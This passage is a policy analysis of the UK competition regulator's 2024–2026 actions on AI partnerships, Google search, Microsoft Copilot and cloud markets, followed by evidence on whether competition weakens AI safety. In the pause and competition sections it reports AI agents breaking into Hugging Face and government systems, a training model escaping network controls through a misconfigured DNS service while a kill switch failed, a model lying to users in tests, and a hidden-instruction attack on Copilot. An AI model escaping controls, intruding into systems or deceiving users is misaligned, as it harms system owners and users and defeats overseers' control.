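|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Microsoft and Mistral AI | Merger control | Outside the merger rules | Nothing | None |
| 4 September 2024 | Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff | Merger control | A merger, but no serious competition concern | Nothing | None |
| 27 September 2024 | Amazon and Anthropic | Merger control | Outside the merger rules | Nothing | None |
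| 19 November 2024 | Google and Anthropic | Merger control | Outside the merger rules | Nothing | None |
| 5 March 2025 | Microsoft and OpenAI | Merger control | Outside the merger rules | Nothing, though the partners changed their terms during the review | None |
| July 2025 | Cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft | Market investigation | Harm to competition; recommendation to open SMS cases | Nothing | None |
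| 10 October 2025 | Google search | SMS designation | AI Overviews and AI Mode in, Gemini assistant out | Report some acquisitions in advance | None |
| October 2025 and early 2026 | Apple's and Google's mobile platforms | SMS designation, then voluntary commitments | Commitments on app distribution in place of conduct requirements | Report some acquisitions; keep their promises | None |
| 31 March 2026 | Cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft | The CMA's choice of priorities | No SMS cases for now | Nothing binding | None |
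| 3 June 2026 | Google search | SMS conduct requirement | In force | Let publishers keep content out of AI features and fine-tuning; credit sources; publish compliance reports | Slight: users can check answers more easily |
| 16 October 2026 | Microsoft's business software, including Copilot | Proposed SMS designation | Final decision due by 13 February 2027 | Nothing yet | None yet |
| 24 November 2026 | Meta's Muse agent | Consumer law | Talks continue | Nothing by order; Meta made its terms fairer | Slight, for Muse's users |

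### Five partnership reviews

None of the CMA's five reviews of deals between technology groups and AI developers reached the in-depth stage, and in four of them it concluded that it had no power over the deal. Two of the reviews were very short. After two weeks of public comment, the CMA formally opened the Microsoft and Mistral case and decided it a day later (*Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry*, 2024). Its review of Google's partnership with Anthropic took under four weeks from the formal start (*Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry*, 2024).

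The Inflection case slightly extended the CMA's reach. In March 2024 Microsoft hired several employees of Inflection, which made AI models and the chatbot Pi, and acquired some of its assets without buying the company. *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* explains that the CMA treated this as a merger but saw no realistic prospect that it would substantially lessen competition. A technology group therefore cannot count on avoiding merger control by hiring a developer's team instead of buying the developer.

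The CMA could not investigate Amazon's deal with Anthropic as a merger because the deal met neither of the required sales tests. Amazon had invested $4 billion by March 2024, its cloud service had become Anthropic's main provider, and it had gained a right to consult Anthropic's management on significant business issues. In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA said that such terms could in principle contribute to material influence. It did not have to decide whether they did in this case, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million threshold then in force and the CMA found no product or service of which the two companies together supplied 25% in the UK. Neither test considers how dangerous a developer's model is.

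The same deal might qualify if Amazon made it today, under the new test for companies with a large share of some UK market. Mondaq (2026) reports that the CMA's cloud investigation put Amazon's share of cloud services at up to 40%, and the test requires 33%. But the CMA can refer a completed deal for in-depth investigation only within four months of its completion or of learning the main facts, whichever is later. It can almost certainly no longer refer Amazon's original investments.

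The CMA may catch future stakes more easily, because Google, as a designated firm, would probably have to tell it before raising a stake in Anthropic past 15%. That duty lets the CMA examine how the purchase would affect competition, but not other aspects of the developer.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the terms that changed

Timing also limited the Microsoft–OpenAI review, the longest of the five. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and later admitted that it has had material influence over the company since then. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) explains that the CMA did not investigate at the time because OpenAI was not selling anything in Britain, and that the deadline for investigating the 2019 investment had since passed. The CMA could therefore consider only whether Microsoft had moved from influencing OpenAI's commercial policy to controlling it.

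The CMA examined Microsoft's influence over OpenAI because of what happened in November 2023, when the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft received less than an hour's notice of the dismissal. It offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who wanted to follow him, most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. The CMA read internal documents from both companies and decided that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of these events.

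A safety regulator with those documents would have asked why the directors had acted, but the CMA needed to know only that their reasons had nothing to do with Microsoft. A footnote cites an article in which two of the former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, argued that AI firms should not govern themselves.

The published decision, which omits confidential passages, mentions safety work once. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided how to divide its resources between research and training, safety work and commercial products. The CMA was considering this as a sign of OpenAI's independence from Microsoft, so the share that went to safety did not matter to the case.

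The partnership looked quite different by the end of the review, almost 15 months after it began:

- Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the non-profit's board in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024.
- OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 from investors that included Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia as well as Microsoft.
- In January 2025 Microsoft stopped being the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's new computing capacity. It kept the right to make the first offer on new capacity, and remained the only host for the service through which other businesses build on OpenAI's models.

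The CMA relied on these changes when it found that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, "particularly in light of recent developments" that had reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computing power. This is the best example of a company loosening its terms while the CMA had a frontier AI case open, though the CMA did not claim to have caused it. OpenAI's need for computing power was growing very fast, which gave both companies a commercial reason to renegotiate, and American and European authorities were asking about the partnership too.

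The review may still have helped OpenAI to bargain, because a company seeking better terms from its largest investor can use a regulator's investigation of that investor as leverage. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it. In September 2024 it changed its account and described how Microsoft could use its hold over five critical inputs, though the CMA has redacted most of that description.

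If the review did loosen the terms, it could have either helped or harmed safety. OpenAI's non-profit board grew from four members to ten, most of them independent, and one new member, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist who works on AI safety. Nothing in the decision links his appointment to the CMA. The new terms also freed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a data centre venture with a planned initial investment of $100 billion. In the race model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, such extra resources help safety only if the market is uncrowded.

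### Why the CMA left Gemini out

Google's designation is the only one so far to include products built on a frontier developer's own models. When the CMA opened the search case in January 2025, it expected to include the Gemini assistant, Google's direct competitor to ChatGPT, whenever the assistant used Google's search infrastructure. By October it had decided to leave the assistant out, for reasons set out in *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025).

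The CMA looked at how Google supplies Gemini and how people use it. Google explained that for a minority of prompts, Gemini writes a search query, sends it to Google Search and receives ranked results. It then combines them with other material to generate an original answer, a process called grounding. The CMA concluded that Gemini used Google's search engine, but that this did not make it a search engine. Gemini also had its own app, brand and subscription.

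The CMA's figures suggested that people used Gemini very little compared with Google Search. Queries of every kind to all the main AI assistants came to between 5% and 10% of the number put to Google Search, and Gemini's share was below 1%, excluding business users. In a consumer survey, between 5% and 9% of people used AI assistants frequently or most often for each of three tasks, such as finding a product to buy. In interviews, regular users of assistants said they still used ordinary search engines, sometimes to check the assistant's answers.

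Publishers and a group of economists wanted Gemini included, while the consumer group Which? supported leaving it out. In *KGI Comments on SMS Investigation into Google's General Search Services* (2025), the Knight Georgetown Institute, a research body at Georgetown University, expressed unease about treating Gemini as a regular "user" of search. This objection has some force because Google owns both products and sets the terms on which Gemini and rival assistants can use its search results.

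The CMA's designation covers AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of Google's results, and AI Mode, which lets people put longer questions to the search engine. Including them was an easy decision because both are part of the search product and Google agreed to their inclusion. Google builds these features on Gemini models, so closely related models fall under the CMA's rules when their answers appear in Google Search but not when they appear in the Gemini app. That boundary is sensible for a rule about search, but it would be odd for a rule about dangerous models.

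The CMA can still add Gemini to the designation. It has promised to consult the public first, although the law does not require this. It suggested looking at how much people use Gemini for search, what else they use it for, and how closely it depends on Google's search infrastructure. Macfarlanes' *Key takeaways from the CMA's first round of SMS designations* points out that the CMA could also open a further investigation into a similar or connected activity at any time during the designation.

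The argument that Gemini is small has weakened since 2025, given the user numbers that Lesh reports. Even so, the CMA has said it would bring in only Gemini's "general search" uses. Its coding tools, its agents and the training of the next model would probably stay out.

### The rule about publishers' content

*Google's general search and search advertising services* (2025) records that the CMA consulted on a package of conduct requirements in January 2026. The requirement it imposed in June lets publishers keep their material out of AI Overviews and other AI features of search without leaving Google's results. Google must also credit publishers with clear links in AI-generated results. After the consultation, the CMA added a right to refuse fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on selected material. The British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction*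 (2026) describes the rule more broadly, as letting publishers stop Google from using their work to train its models at all.

On either reading, this is the closest the CMA has come to regulating how a frontier developer trains its models. It was meant to strengthen news organisations' position in negotiations with Google. A model trained without the newspapers that object would know less about the news and would be no harder to misuse. Clear links do have the modest benefit of making it easier for readers to catch a wrong answer.

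The reporting duty is more useful as a precedent, because a frontier AI law could require safety reports from developers in much the same form. Google must publish reports on its compliance, with supporting data, every six months for the first year. It has nine months, until early March 2027, to make all the changes.

Other rules for Google search were still pending after June. In September the CMA revised its proposals for helping people choose a search provider on Android phones and in the Chrome browser.

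### Why the CMA brought Copilot in

The CMA opened its Microsoft case on 14 May 2026. Its proposal treats five kinds of software as a single activity: operating systems for personal computers, operating systems for servers, office software, security software and databases. The Legal 500 lists the Microsoft 365 Copilot family under office software.

Copilot has its own name, and businesses often pay for it separately, so it might have been left out, as Gemini was. The difference seems to be that Copilot works inside Word, Excel and Outlook and draws on the customer's own files and messages, which makes it more like AI Overviews than the Gemini app. When the CMA launched the case, it cited the arrival of AI agents in familiar workplace tools as part of the background.

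Copilot is also one of the products that Microsoft's rivals say they are losing to. One AI company, which the CMA did not name, complained about the free version of Copilot that comes with many Microsoft licences. Its submission (Anonymous provider of AI services, 2026) cited an estimate by the research firm Gartner that Microsoft has 77% of the market for office software that businesses use as an online service. A designation that left Copilot out would have covered the software that brings in customers but not the product that Microsoft may be using that software to promote.

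The CMA's plans for Copilot all concern choice and price. According to The Legal 500, the CMA may require Microsoft to give other AI suppliers the same access to its software and data as Copilot has, stop favouring Copilot in its default settings, sell Copilot separately from its office suites, and give notice before changing the interfaces that rivals depend on. Rival suppliers told the CMA that whether these interfaces exist matters less than whether they allow everything Microsoft's own products can do.

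Frontier developers would mostly gain from such rules. OpenAI and Anthropic would have a better chance of selling their assistants to Microsoft's customers, and designating Microsoft would impose no duties on them. OpenAI would be competing with Copilot while also supplying models for it.

Equal access would make customers' security harder to manage, because more agents from more companies could read a firm's email and files. Each would be another target for the kind of hidden instruction that worked on Copilot in the EchoLeak case. Notice periods could also delay security fixes if Microsoft had to wait before changing an interface, so the CMA would need to exempt emergencies.

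The proposed designation also covers some functions of Agent 365, which organisations use to track their AI agents and control what those agents can access. The CMA is interested in it as part of Microsoft's security software, which it suspects Microsoft of bundling unfairly. Separating those products could let customers choose better controls for their agents, though some might buy none.

### Cloud services and app stores

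Microsoft and Amazon also run many of the data centres where frontier developers train and operate their models. If the CMA had designated the two companies in cloud services, it would have had lasting powers over an input that every large training run needs.

The independent group that ran the CMA's cloud investigation wanted the CMA to open cases under the digital markets rules. In July 2025 it found that both companies had entrenched market power and that customers rarely switched provider. It could have imposed remedies itself, but thought the digital markets rules would let the CMA adjust its demands as the technology changed. On 31 March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to open those cases for now, after the two companies offered changes to their fees and technical connections. Slaughter and May's *Cloud remains central to CMA's approach as it announces investigation* lists the government's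 growth-focused steer as one reason for the decision.

The board's decision probably did little harm to safety, since conduct requirements for cloud services would have dealt with switching and prices. But it weakens the claim that the CMA could influence frontier developers through computing power, because the CMA chose to negotiate instead of following its own inquiry group's recommendation.

In October 2025 the CMA designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA announces actions on business software and cloud services*. It then accepted voluntary commitments from them on app distribution instead of imposing conduct requirements. This affects frontier developers because ChatGPT and Claude reach phones largely through the two companies' app stores. Mondaq sees an important difference between accepting commitments from a designated firm and letting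 a firm avoid designation. If Apple breaks its commitments, the CMA can go straight to drafting a requirement, whereas if Amazon does, the CMA must first investigate whether to designate it.

An article on Mondaq questions whether the CMA is under-using its new powers. The CMA would answer that talks get results sooner, and they did on cloud fees. It is still pressing both companies. *Business software and cloud services* (2026) reports that on 19 November the CMA asked cloud developers how they use identity and access management, the systems that control what people and programs can access. The CMA is interested because these systems make it harder to use two cloud providers at once, though they also limit what a misbehaving AI agent can access.

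### Training, testing, internal use and incidents

Much of what worries MPs about frontier AI happens before a product reaches the public, or becomes known only if the developer reports it. Of the twelve actions, only one, the fine-tuning rule for Google, concerns training. None concerns testing before release, developers' internal use of their models, or incident reporting.

A more generous count would include the Microsoft–OpenAI review, because the terms governing the computing power OpenAI trains on changed during it. But the CMA did not order those changes, and they gave OpenAI more capacity without requiring anything in return. The review was also a fair test of the argument from leverage. OpenAI had a case pending for well over a year, and the published decision mentions no safety measure offered by OpenAI or requested by the CMA.

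In November 2026, the CMA came closest to checking an AI product before release. Meta told the CMA some weeks in advance that the Muse agent was coming to Britain, and made its terms fairer to consumers after the two had talked. The CMA said that consumer law applies to such agents, that suppliers must explain the agents' risks and limits, and that it would watch how Muse behaves in practice.

The CMA and three other regulators have set up an online form where customers can describe their experience of Muse or other AI agents. The form could become a useful source of complaints about products, but it depends on customers noticing a problem, and developers do not have to report anything. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the victim was another company and the agents were not working for a customer, so the form would not have caught the incident and consumer law would have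 given the CMA little to enforce.

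## Does competition make firms cut safety?

The CMA has so far done little to make frontier models safer directly, but its rules could affect safety by changing how hard developers compete. How much this matters depends on whether competition makes firms less careful. Models of AI races derive that result from assumptions about how companies behave, so they cannot confirm it. Firms' behaviour is better evidence. Frontier developers have weakened safety promises because of their rivals, but they have also stopped valuable work despite the competition. Economists have measured the effect in older industries, where competition made some firms less safe and others safer.

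### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and explains how it chooses safeguards for models that have them. Under the April 2025 version, if a rival releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It would first have to rigorously confirm what the rival had done and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

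Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. OpenAI's reasoning is sound for criminal misuse, because a refusal by OpenAI prevents less harm if a criminal can get the same help from a careless rival. The reasoning is much weaker for a model that acts on its own, because a rival's badly controlled model does not make an escape by OpenAI's model any less harmful.

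The condition that a developer stay ahead of its rival limits how far standards could fall. Two developers with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other, since each would have to remain the more careful of the two. But a third company with no such rule could lead both to lower their standards, and this becomes more likely as the number of companies grows. As an invented example, if each rival had an independent 10% chance in any year of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards, the chance that at least one did so would be 19% with two rivals and 41% with five.

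Under the framework, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI does not have to announce when this affects a decision.

In the original 2023 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. By October 2024, a footnote allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest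 protections would set the pace. Google DeepMind similarly said in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 that whether it adopted some measures might depend on whether others did too.

These texts are good evidence that people inside the companies expect rivalry to affect safety, because admitting this is embarrassing for a developer. They are weaker evidence that rivalry has already done so, and no developer appears to have announced that it was lowering its safeguards under such a clause. OpenAI's clause may not survive, because the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

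### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but paused nine months later. This was the last of five times in 2026 that OpenAI or Anthropic held back work they could have sold or built on.

| When | Company | What it held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of training meant for products; its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that the Astra model could be dangerous in cyber attacks |
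| Late August | Anthropic | Some higher-risk training, for several weeks | Break-ins by Claude models during tests |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | A model in training reached the internet |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests |
| November to January | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model, by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

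Some of these decisions slowed OpenAI's work or used more computing power. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said in August that staff could not continue their work for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases.

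The September halt followed a failure of OpenAI's controls. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that a research model got around the company's network barriers through a badly configured DNS service, which translates web names into addresses. Fladgate reports that an automated kill switch also failed on 20 September, and that a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

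GPT-6.1 Astra is a rarer case, because OpenAI had a product nearly ready to sell. The model was good at lying to users during testing, and Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI lost an update, not its place in the market, because GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale earlier that month. It released that earlier model even though it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach the highest danger level for cyber attacks in the framework, and had said that a model at this level needed stronger safeguards.

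### Why they stopped

Several pressures besides conscience could explain the pauses. Altman said that the shift towards safety would have a cost but was worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026)). *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes a public alarmed by hacks and major outages. Politicians were also acting. California's governor ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws ten days before OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and the White House met the laboratories' leaders the day after the cancellation.

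Liability probably mattered too. OpenAI's agents had entered government systems in Australia and the United States, and the owners of those systems can sue or prosecute. There was also a commercial motive, since few businesses want an assistant that lies to them.

Anthropic's November decision is the hardest to explain in these ways, because Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. The company moved more than 100 extra employees to safety work and said it had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. But one main purpose of the delay was to protect the model's weights from theft, and a company has good reason to protect its most valuable property whether or not it cares about public safety. Amodei also announced the delay in an essay asking for laws that would bind Anthropic's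 rivals, so the delay helped him make his case.

Some of these pressures work through competition. Customers alarmed about a firm's safety need another firm to switch to, so having several rivals can make a reputation for safety more valuable, at least among customers who care about safety.

The pauses show that developers sometimes hold back despite rivalry, but not how much longer they would have paused without rivals. A six-week delay also gives up fairly little. With the contest sensitivity that Gan assumes, it would reduce the chance of winning for one of three evenly matched laboratories from 33% to about 31%.

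The companies' own statements suggest that competition shortens their pauses. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September halt as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It also said it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)). Anthropic's short voluntary wait between models also fits this view, since Amodei wants the law to impose a much longer one. Both companies would benefit from rules that slowed their competitors, so their statements deserve some scepticism.

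Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit working on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify, and thought the companies still lacked serious preventative controls.

### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

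For each risk they knew well, the experts divided 100 points between five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show what they expected over five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carried on as before, and then assuming that they took pragmatic, cost-effective measures against the risks.

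The experts gave competitive dynamics, the study's term for race dynamics, an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 if nothing changed. This put it level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyber attacks at the top of the list. They estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%), which fell to about 7% with pragmatic measures.

The experts' estimate for competitive dynamics fell by well over half, a larger proportion than for the other leading risks. Their estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyber attacks fell by a little under half. The experts seem to have thought racing was one of the easier dangers to reduce. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures, so one expert may have imagined a treaty and another voluntary standards.

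The study is less useful for deciding whether competition makes firms cut safety, because its definition of the risk assumed that it does. The experts read that developers or states racing for advantage would be more likely to release unsafe systems, and then rated how much harm would follow. An expert who doubted the connection could express that only by giving a low score.

The size of the figures is also uncertain. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, so 16.6% is less striking than it would be alone. The experts were not trained forecasters, and domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do. Some had volunteered, and the more worried may have been more likely to do so. Only 20% of the 826 people invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. All the experts answered before the break-ins and pauses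 of 2026.

The same panel also rated power centralization, in which a few organisations gain most of the power and benefits from AI. It put the chance of catastrophe from this at 18%, or 11% with pragmatic measures. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, power centralization came second, while competitive dynamics was not in the top five. If the experts are right, a policy that reduced racing by leaving AI to one or two companies could replace a risk they think manageable with one they think is harder to reduce.

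### Nuclear plants and the safety floor

Measurement is better evidence than expert opinion, and economists studying other industries have compared firms' records from before and after competition increased.

From the late 1990s, as American states opened their electricity markets, utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to independent companies. The utilities could generally recover their costs through regulated prices, but the new owners earned money only by selling power. Critics feared that the new owners would skimp on safety.

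Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared the safety records of reactors that utilities sold with those of reactors they kept, before and after the sales. The records included unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not get worse at the sold reactors, and on some measures it improved. The comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed in similar ways without the sales.

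The new owners had a strong reason to avoid trouble, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that operating performance rose by about 10%, mainly because shutdowns became shorter. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every plant and can order a reactor to close, so an owner that neglected safety risked a shutdown. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers, the owners of all reactors must also contribute, at well over $100 million each, so each company has a financial interest in how carefully the others behave.

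The comparison has two limits. The sales put reactors under commercial pressure but also left ownership more concentrated, so they did not simply increase competition. And Hausman could measure only small events. A core meltdown is so rare that a slightly higher chance of one would not show up in ten years of records, and the same would be true of the worst outcomes from AI.

Frontier AI has a little of this structure. A developer can now lose days of training when an agent escapes, much as a reactor owner loses days of sales after a fault. But no inspector can order the developer to stop, so it decides whether to stop and for how long. Some legal duties exist, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company protects models covered by the EU's AI Act. The company also says that its own framework deals with cases in which its practices go beyond legal requirements. Those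 additional practices are the ones that rivalry can weaken, and at present they include most of what kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market.

OpenAI wants to require structured safety documentation before a frontier training run continues. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI compares this documentation with the evidence that aviation and nuclear companies must produce, though it admits that AI is not ready for the same rigour. OpenAI would also judge its own evidence, whereas regulators can reject what aviation and nuclear companies submit.

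### Hospitals and what buyers can see

English hospitals have competed twice, under different rules and with opposite results. In the 1990s they competed in the NHS internal market for contracts from health authorities and some family doctors, and could negotiate prices. Information on the quality of care was scarce, and hospitals' death rates were not public until 1999.

Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Katherine Green (2004), in *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?*, studied death rates after heart attacks in this period. Hospitals facing more competition had slightly higher death rates, after allowing for differences in their patients and areas. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Denise Gossage, 2008) gives a likely explanation. Hospitals facing competition cut their waiting times, which purchasers could see, but had higher death rates among heart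 attack patients, which purchasers could not see.

The government reintroduced competition in 2006, but this time patients could choose their hospital, better information on quality was available, and the national tariff had replaced most negotiated prices. In *Death by Market Power*, Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) compared hospitals in areas where patients had many alternatives with those where they had few, before and after the reform. They measured concentration with an index that adds up the squares of the hospitals' market shares, so it falls when patients are spread more evenly. A 10% fall in the index was associated with a fall of nearly 3% in the death rate after heart attacks, or about three fewer deaths for every 100, and costs did not rise.

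Critics of a similar study pointed out that heart attack patients do not choose their hospital, because an ambulance takes them to one. Supporters reply that the death rate is a sign of how well a whole hospital is run, and that managers who must attract patients for planned operations improve all of it. This is plausible, but the mechanism is indirect. The health service also changed in other ways between the two periods, so the reversal does not prove that fixed prices and better information were responsible, though economic theory would suggest that explanation. Under the tariff, hospitals had most reason to improve the aspects of quality that people could see.

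AI developers can compete on price, and their customers can judge a model's speed and skill far more easily than its safety. For example, users would have found it hard to notice when GPT-6.1 Astra was lying to them. The lesson from the 1990s therefore seems to apply more closely to frontier AI than the lesson from 2006.

Better information could change this, as it may have done for hospitals, but some of the measures developers propose are not much help to outsiders. OpenAI wants to base common safety thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from its internal code, that nobody outside the company can check them, and that its chief scientist admits they are hard to compare between laboratories. The rival clauses have the same problem, because OpenAI cannot rigorously confirm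 that a competitor has weak safeguards unless somebody can inspect that competitor.

### Banks, garages and who bears the harm

In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), Michael Keeley argued that competition contributed to the many American bank failures of the 1980s. The government insured most deposits, so depositors had little reason to care how their bank used the money. In his account, banks had still been cautious while rules kept competitors out, because this made a bank licence valuable and a bank that failed would lose it. Competition reduced the value of a licence, so banks had less to lose. Using data on large banking groups, he found that those with more market power held more capital and paid lower interest rates to uninsured lenders, a sign that those lenders thought them safer.

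John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò (2005) reached the opposite result in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, using a mathematical model rather than data. Their model also accounts for how borrowers behave. A bank with few competitors charges more for loans, and borrowers who owe more take bigger gambles, so more of them default. In later work with Abu Al Jalal, they tested the idea on about 2,500 small American banks and a large international sample, and found that banks in more concentrated markets were more likely to fail. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo (2010) argued that both effects operate, so risk may first fall and then rise as more banks enter. The question remains open after more than 30 years, even though banking has far better data than AI.

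Keeley's mechanism carries over to AI fairly well. Gan's model includes the same effect, and Amodei's remark that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart does not suggest that any of them has a secure position. Boyd and De Nicolò's mechanism depends on customers who take more risk when they pay more, and such customers are hard to find in AI. The nearest case might be businesses that a dominant developer's prices push towards cheaper, less careful models.

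Regulators make banks hold a minimum amount of capital because other people pay when a bank fails. The private garages that test cars' exhaust emissions in New York State show the same problem in a simpler form. *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, by Victor Manuel Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues (2013), examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 of these garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Drivers wanted their cars to pass, and the people who breathed the extra pollution had no say in which garage drivers chose.

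The cars in the study had to meet legal standards, so it is also a warning about relying on competing businesses to enforce minimum safety standards. If developers choose and pay the outside auditors they promised in the White House Accord, and several firms compete for the work, strict auditors may lose clients as strict garages did. Under Amodei's proposed law, government agencies or licensed organisations would do the testing, and a regulator could block a model. That would reduce the pressure on auditors to be lenient, provided that developers do not choose which organisation tests their models.

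Developers bear part of the harm from their most visible accidents. When an agent enters a government's computers, the victim is easy to identify and can punish the developer, which helps explain why OpenAI acted so quickly in September. But if a criminal uses a model to defraud a thousand strangers, each loses a little and may never learn which model was involved. Competition is more likely to weaken safeguards against that kind of harm.
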